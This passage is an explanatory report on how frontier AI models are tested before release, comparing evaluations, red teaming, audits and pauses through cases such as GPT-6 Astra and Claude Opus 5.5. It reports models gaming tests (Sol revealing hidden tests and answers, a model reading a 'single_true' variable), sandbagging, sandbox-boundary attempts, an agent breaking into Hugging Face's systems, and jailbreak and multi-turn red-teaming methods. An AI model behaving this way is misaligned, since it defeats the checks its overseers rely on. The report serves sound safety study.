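# Testing frontier AI models before release, compared with external audits, red teaming and fixed-length pauses

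## What are the four approaches, and what question does each answer?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models, and people use them to write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can also help someone break into a network or work towards a biological weapon, and a model acting on its own can do damage that nobody asked for. Developers, governments and researchers have proposed four main ways to limit these risks: evaluating a model before release, attacking it to find its weak points (red teaming), having outsiders audit the company that built it, and pausing development for a period set in advance.

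Evaluation, red teaming and auditing produce information about a model or a company, while a pause provides time. This difference underlies much of the argument over whether development should slow when test results give cause, or for a set period regardless of the results. People often discuss the four approaches as competing policies, and they do compete for staff, money and weeks on the schedule.

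### How a frontier model comes to be

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of development, which overlap in practice. In pre-training, developers train the model on a very large collection of text, images and other data, from which it gradually learns patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. In post-training, developers train the base model further, using selected examples and rewarding the outputs they want. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications, so some testing happens well before a release.

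Developers then build a system around the model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Some components are meant to prevent harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. Others add ability, notably "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The next stage is deployment. In internal deployment, a developer uses the model within the company, often before the public can. After release to customers or the public, the developer monitors how people use the system and keeps updating it.

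Evaluators mostly test models between the later rounds of post-training and release, although companies now also test throughout development, as Business Standard reported in November 2026. Red teamers need a fairly complete model to attack, so they tend to start late and can continue after release. Auditors can work at any stage because they examine the company. A pause can also come at any stage. One before pre-training delays the model's creation, while one just before release delays public access, though the company may already be using the model for its own research.

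### What each approach can find out

Evaluators start with a stated question about a model and build tasks to answer it. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in real software. Testers bring out the model's full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time, a process called elicitation. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when left to choose, such as whether it deceives its user or goes beyond its instructions.

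A model may be able to write a convincing lie but hardly ever tell one, so capability and propensity need different tests. A capability test with weak elicitation understates the danger, because a criminal will push the model as hard as possible. In a propensity test, pushing the model spoils the result, because the tester wants to know what it does unprompted.

Developers use capability results to make decisions by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have promised to apply stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops a capable model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring its use. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. They also report that several companies released new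 models that year with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Test results can also be misleading if a model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and they warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

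Test results also depend on whether testers examined the bare model or the model behind its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls, and that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm once someone builds it into a scaffold that chains many tool calls together. Small changes, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can alter the potential for misuse while the model itself stays the same. Testers therefore switch the filters off to measure ability and leave them on to measure protection. Someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) gets the ability without the filters.

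Red teaming is an open-ended search for ways to make a system fail, carried out by people or machines acting as adversaries. Red teamers want to know whether anyone can find a way through, whereas an evaluator poses a set question. According to Business Standard, the usual methods include misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Brundage and colleagues compare red teaming to penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a client's computers with permission, looking for failures that nobody had listed and chaining small weaknesses together. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that none does, because the outcome depends on the attackers' skill and time.

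Red teaming and evaluation overlap in practice, because a scored and repeatable test can use a red teamer's tactics. Anthropic recommended such tests in a paper of 13 November 2026, which Business Standard summarised. In these tests, one AI model plays the user and adapts to the tested model's answers. In Anthropic's example, the user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and the purpose is clear only from the whole conversation.

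An external audit is an outside check of a developer's claims, practices and records against stated criteria. The auditors judge whether the company does what it claims to do and whether that is good enough. In an external evaluation, which is narrower, people outside the company test its model. The British and American government institutes did this before some models were released, and Brundage and colleagues note that the institutes found safety problems that the developers then addressed. METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, did something closer to an audit when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first examples of the lightest grade of audit in their scheme.

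The difference matters because an accurate test can still mislead. A company runs many models and versions at once, and outsiders may test the well-behaved public product while a riskier one operates inside the company. An auditor with enough access can ask about both. The material the auditor reviews may include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with deeper, continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and documents, close to what an employee has.

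A calendar-based pause is a halt or delay whose length is set in advance, regardless of test results. It answers no question about the model. It delays harmless and dangerous models equally, and what people learn during the pause depends on how they use the time. The best-known proposal is the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months. A conditional pause begins or ends when a stated condition is met, such as a failed test, so it requires evaluations or something like them. A calendar-based pause doesn't need them, which is much of its appeal to people who distrust the tests.

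Real cases can mix fixed-length and conditional pauses. In a post on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a waiting period (also called a deployment lag), a fixed time after training during which nobody may use a new model to build its successors. This pauses only one use of the model. The company chose 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Anthropic had also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. That delay had a minimum of six weeks, and Amodei said it would last longer if progress on safety and security fell short.

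The approaches also differ in how long they take, though there is little public information about evaluations. Outside testers mostly work under private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the public rarely sees the terms. Government schemes give a rough idea of the time involved. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. For audits, Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest grade takes from a few weeks to a few months and that the next grade takes months at least. The most thorough audits, which nobody can yet carry out, would take years.

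| | Evaluation | Red teaming | External audit | Calendar-based pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people examine** | A model's abilities or tendencies, on set tasks | A model, usually together with its safeguards | A developer's claims, practices and records | Nothing |
| **Who does it** | The developer, a government institute or other outside testers | Specialists inside or outside the company, or other AI models | Independent auditors | The developer, by choice, agreement or law |
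| **When** | Mostly between post-training and release | Late in development and after release | At any stage, once or continuously | Before pre-training, internal deployment or release |
| **What it can output** | A score, or a finding that testers cannot rule out a danger | Working attacks, or a search that found none | A judgement, with a stated level of confidence | Time |
| **Decision it feeds** | Whether a model has reached a threshold and which safeguards it needs | What to repair | Whether others can rely on the developer's word | None directly; it postpones decisions |
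| **Typical cost in time** | Varies by contract; up to 30 days in the US voluntary scheme | No natural end; budget or launch date decides | Weeks to months; years for the deepest kind | Its own length, from 14 days to six months in the cases above |

### How the approaches took shape

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) described external audits, in which outside auditors would get privileged and secured access to private information to check a developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. Nobody had yet established techniques or best practices for these audits.

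Outside testing became a visible part of releasing a frontier model in 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it let outside experts probe the model. A team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In November the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which produced a declaration that the most advanced AI poses particular safety risks. Around the time of the summit, the United Kingdom and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models.

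The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

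Most of this work is still voluntary or run by the developers themselves. Under President Biden, the leading American companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new institute. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had started to write some practices into law. In November, Business Standard reported that much of the testing still took place inside the companies. The US executive order of June 2026 does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

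Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make government review compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release, for a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

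## How is a frontier model evaluated before release?

Because evaluators can't test for a catastrophe directly, they work out how one could happen, identify the steps a person would find hardest, and test whether the model can carry them out or help someone else do so. The developer compares the results with its capability thresholds to decide what protection the model needs. It publishes much of this in a system card, a document released with the model.

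### From a feared harm to a threshold

A developer first chooses which risks to track. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, a model's ability to do the research that produces better models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), which summarises the company's system cards, covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways the company didn't intend.

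The developer then writes a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and by which route. OpenAI has one for novices who want to reproduce a known biological threat. It hypothesizes that laboratory work holds them back, especially because they lack tacit knowledge (what people learn by practice and rarely write down) and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Another covers experts who want to create a new and more dangerous threat. OpenAI thinks their obstacles include having original ideas and designing the pathogen. It therefore uses troubleshooting questions to test for the first danger and prediction tasks with proteins and viruses to test for the second. If OpenAI is wrong about what holds novices back, even excellent troubleshooting tests could miss the danger.

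In *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days before the model's release, OpenAI described two ways the model could cause severe harm through cyberattacks. A criminal could use it to attack well-protected systems, or the model could attack them without being asked. An unprompted attack could happen during training or internal deployment, so safeguards that start at release would come too late to prevent it.

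A capability threshold links the threat model to what the developer must do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical or biological weapons and another, CB-2, for novel ones.

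These thresholds are all described in words. To compare a model with them, evaluators need tasks they can score, and somebody has to decide which score counts as reaching each threshold.

### Question sets

The simplest tests are sets of questions. OpenAI gave Astra 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question presents a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. The 36 virology experts SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its "indicative threshold" at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A model that reaches this threshold may have reached the level described in words.

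OpenAI used four question sets to judge whether Astra could help novices:

| Question set | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

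One of these results depends on how refusals are counted. Astra often declined to answer the tacit-knowledge questions, and it passes the threshold only if most of those refusals count as successes. OpenAI counts all of them as successes, which gives an upper bound. When SecureBio ran its own virology test on Astra, it excluded the questions Astra refused, which gave a score of 57.8%. Developers can avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

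Scores also depend on how testers elicit the model's abilities. OpenAI tried different prompts and scaffolds, and describes the results as a lower bound because further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more ability. A model can also score well for the wrong reason. In one protein test, OpenAI gave the model five candidates without telling it that exactly one would bind to the target. Some interim versions worked this out from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

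Governments are beginning to acquire their own question sets. DualChem, which the data company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing center, has 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got roughly 67%. The models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

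Scale has kept the questions private, so developers can't train on them. But DualChem has the same limitation as the virology set, because a correct answer can still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

### Agent tasks and simulated attacks

For computer security, evaluators can test something much closer to the harm they fear. They put the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), give it tools and a goal, and check what it achieves. In ExploitBench, for instance, the model gets a known flaw in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, along with the source code and the patch that fixed the flaw. It has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the program. The benchmark has 41 such flaws. An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code, and any attempt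 that runs arbitrary code earns full marks for that flaw.

Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI concluded that memory may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different V8 flaw that was already public and broke in through that one. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Its results are more informative because Astra couldn't have remembered the answers. Astra still wrote working exploits far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported (zero-days).

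Longer tests simulate a multi-step attack on a network. Irregular, an outside security company, ran several suites of tests on Astra in sandboxes without access to the public internet. In one suite, CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of ten long offensive tasks at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, while Sol solved six tasks. In a separate set of shorter challenges, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evasion. The weaker evasion result matters for the threat model because real networks have defenders who try to spot intruders.

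### A trial with human novices

The threat model for known biological weapons concerns a person who uses an AI model, but a question set tests only the model. In an uplift trial, researchers measure the effect of that use more directly by giving one group access to AI, withholding it from another, and comparing what the two groups accomplish.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first got four hours of training in using AI. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory,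 in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff taught them safety but no biology, and told them what to produce but not how.

The five tasks together modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble two rings of DNA, produce a type of virus that carries genes into cells, and measure RNA. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added partway through. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

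Hong and colleagues' main measure, or primary endpoint, was registered in advance as the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The AI group did better at cell culture, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.

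So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had little power to detect an effect. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them. Given the rates they saw, they calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore ran an analysis, chosen after the fact (post hoc), that pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes AI making success about a quarter less likely, having no effect, and making it more than two and a half times as likely. The estimated probability that AI helps was 85.5%. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed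 21 of them.

Participants' activity records help explain why strong test scores didn't lead to finished work. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. The AI group also lost some confidence in the models' help between weeks two and eight.

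Hong and colleagues conclude that AI models of mid-2025 gave at most a modest benefit. That's reasonable evidence against a very large effect from those models, with those users, over eight weeks, but it doesn't show that AI gave no help. It also leaves open what the models of late 2026 would do, particularly with better tools or more practised users. On the other hand, success was easier in the trial than it would be outside it, because the laboratory came ready-made, the organisers supplied the materials, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

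The trial also weakens the case for using question sets to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Even if a model beats most virologists on written problems, a novice who uses it may still fail to assemble the DNA. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and says further laboratory trials may change that conclusion.

### Tests of tendencies and safeguards

To test propensities, evaluators set up situations where a model could misbehave and see whether it does. OpenAI built such a test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 during a security evaluation. Evaluators gave each model the hardest tasks from that evaluation and left the surrounding security infrastructure open to attack as a shortcut, a set-up known as a honeypot. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran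 these tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the 56% doesn't measure how Sol behaves in ordinary use. Astra's result is weaker evidence of good behaviour if it recognised the test.

Anthropic automates more of the test setup. One Claude model invents a scenario that might lead the tested model to leave its sandbox, then probes how it behaves. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's leading model of September 2026, tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts as minor because the model only read data, stopped at stronger barriers, and reported what it had done.

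Developers then test the safeguards. OpenAI tested both of its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, and Sol refused 59%. In a harder version of the test, an automated attacker adapts over a whole conversation and gets many attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands every one. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the system card on the model alone, without the filters and monitors that its products add.

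### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can approve or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, so these rules may change.

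The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its public summary of the Opus 5.5 tests doesn't name who signed them off. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Business Standard describes Google's evidence as a mixture of automated assessments and manual red teaming by specialist teams. In all three companies, insiders interpret the test results, including any evidence from outsiders.

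### Claude Opus 5.5: past one weapons threshold, short of the next

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and treated it as past the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, a model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

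Anthropic's published reason for the CB-1 decision is that Opus 5.5 is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as able to give such help. Those earlier decisions were also uncertain. Anthropic wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier, that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passed this threshold. Nobody has shown that a novice with Opus 5.5 could make a weapon, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a novice could do so with older models. Anthropic assumed the worse case and applied the corresponding safeguards, including filters that check conversations as they happen.

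CB-2 was the harder decision. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic earlier described this threshold as helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under a later version of its policy, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it could affect the outcome. A model that greatly helps a strong team without replacing its best scientist might meet the old description but not the new one.

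Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's tests, so the decision depended on human experts who searched for the model's weaknesses. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't catch. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't substitute for scarce experts. It published no score for CB-2 that would have changed this conclusion if the model had reached it. The assessment is qualitative, and a different panel could have weighed the same weaknesses differently.

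The margin seemed thin. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same series, Anthropic called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. It reports no known automated test for CB-2 newer than one from May 2026, in which a model designs RNA sequences.

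Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves effort, but it can repeat an earlier mistake. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a release from May, discusses this practice. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8, on the grounds that it didn't go beyond an earlier model, so Opus 4.8 inherited that model's risk profile. For Opus 5.5, the inherited answer on CB-1 is cautious, and a mistake would lead to some unnecessary filtering. The inherited answer on CB-2 is reassuring, so if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it's probably wrong about Opus 5.5 as well. The new expert review of Opus 5.5 is a partial check on this.

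Anthropic also restricted access to some advanced biology that has both good and harmful uses, although it judged the model to be below CB-2. It had done the same for its other most capable models, but it didn't apply these wider restrictions to the weaker Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Section 2*, from the same notes on Anthropic's policy, describes a change that fits this approach. Since February 2026, the company has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on its overall assessment of risk.

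Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5's ability to automate AI research with an internal test built from real engineering problems that its staff had solved. The model scored 55.8%, far below the 85% or so that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score. External testing by METR was consistent with the conclusion that Opus 5.5 could not yet replace them. But the 85% is Anthropic's own estimate, and a test like this stops being informative once models reach the top score. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic's February assessment had rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests.

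### GPT-6 Astra: Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI took about four weeks to reach its decision on Astra. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, making it the first OpenAI model designated Critical. It began the release two days later.

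A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", where hardened means strengthened against attack. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI describes the lower threshold, High, as the ability either to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions.

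The most direct evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, and let it direct up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety but couldn't offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn a newly found flaw into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

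Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra's solutions included new attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI had no score at which a model becomes Critical, so it had to judge whether a browser and an operating system, together with partial successes in Irregular's tests, amounted to "many" hardened systems. It also had to decide whether the hardened targets in its own tests counted for more than the ones that withstood Irregular's. OpenAI took the more cautious reading, though a strict one could have kept Astra at High. This committed it to stronger protection during development as well as at release.

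OpenAI used four prediction tasks to check whether Astra could help experts create novel biological threats. In one, Astra was given laboratory results for 5,000 variants of a virus's outer shell and predicted how well 1,100 others would package their genetic material. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the real one, where 1 would be perfect, and the indicative threshold was 0.600. Astra also fell short on the other three tasks, so OpenAI left its biology rating at High. OpenAI says the thresholds for the three newest tasks were difficult to set and calls them preliminary. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one task also on a statistical baseline.

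The Critical designation delayed parts of the release for several weeks while OpenAI strengthened and tested its safeguards, but it didn't stop the release. The company limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version that refuses such work, with monitors that check for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the monitors may mistake ordinary users' legitimate activity for an attack and pause or stop it, even when the task is unrelated to security.

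## What can a test result show about a model's abilities and rare failures?

A model that completes a task in a fair test can do that task, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the tools, instructions and computing time it was given. Developers rely on both kinds of result. Astra's browser attack helped to place it at Critical in cybersecurity, while its low scores on prediction tasks helped to keep it at High in biology. The attack is much stronger evidence, because Astra might still reach the threshold on the prediction tasks if someone used better tools.

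A success proves an ability only under the conditions of the test. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, on a simulated company network. The network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alert. AISI therefore concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

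### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do if someone brought out its full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report on AI models, argues that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about the test setup if it doesn't say how testers tried to bring out that capability.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an early example of a better scaffold raising a model's test score. In one security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, called Project Naptime, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

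Computing time can affect a model's score as much as the tools it is given. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and stop a run when it reaches a set limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits well above the usual levels. They also let models summarise their earlier work when the models ran out of room, and submit an answer more than once. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, rose by about as much when the limit went from 64,000 tokens to five million.

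Extra computing barely raised scores on two other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, testers already allow up to about 16 million tokens, and nearly doubling that added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. So readers have no standard correction to apply to a published score. AISI suggests in *More compute, more capability* that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. That makes cybersecurity one of the areas where a small budget most understates a model's ability.

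On AISI's own security tasks, models did much better with a larger token budget. AISI estimates an 80% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would need) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed the simulated company attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

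The gap can also widen after release, because the score in the system card stays the same while users build better scaffolds and computing gets cheaper. A run that was too expensive for most criminals at release may be affordable a year later. If a developer offers fine-tuning, or if the weights are public or stolen, other people can also train the model further. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally score higher than older ones when given large budgets, so testing with a fixed budget may understate the newest models' abilities most.

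One remedy is to plot the score against the budget and see whether it's still rising when the test stops. On the simulated company attack, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. On a separate set of 71 security tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. A low score is much better evidence of inability when the curve is flat than when it's still rising, but it isn't proof, because a different scaffold could make the score rise again.

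### When the score depends on how testers treat cheating

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results depending on that decision.

METR's test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes. METR uses the pattern of successes to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

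Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

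| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies far beyond the test's reliable range |

It's hard to defend any of these treatments as correct. If METR counts cheating as failure, it assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, which the cheating prevented anyone from finding out. If it counts cheating as success, it credits Sol with writing software when Sol had found the answer key. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

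METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities, that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That's a sensible way to form a view, but it gives the conclusion less independent support than a successful test would have. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced a result less affected by cheating.

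Even when a model doesn't cheat, a test can have too few hard tasks to measure its ability. AISI's set of narrow security tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this low limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The model's true horizon on such tasks could be a little longer than the test can measure, or many times longer.

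### Three successes in ten, then six

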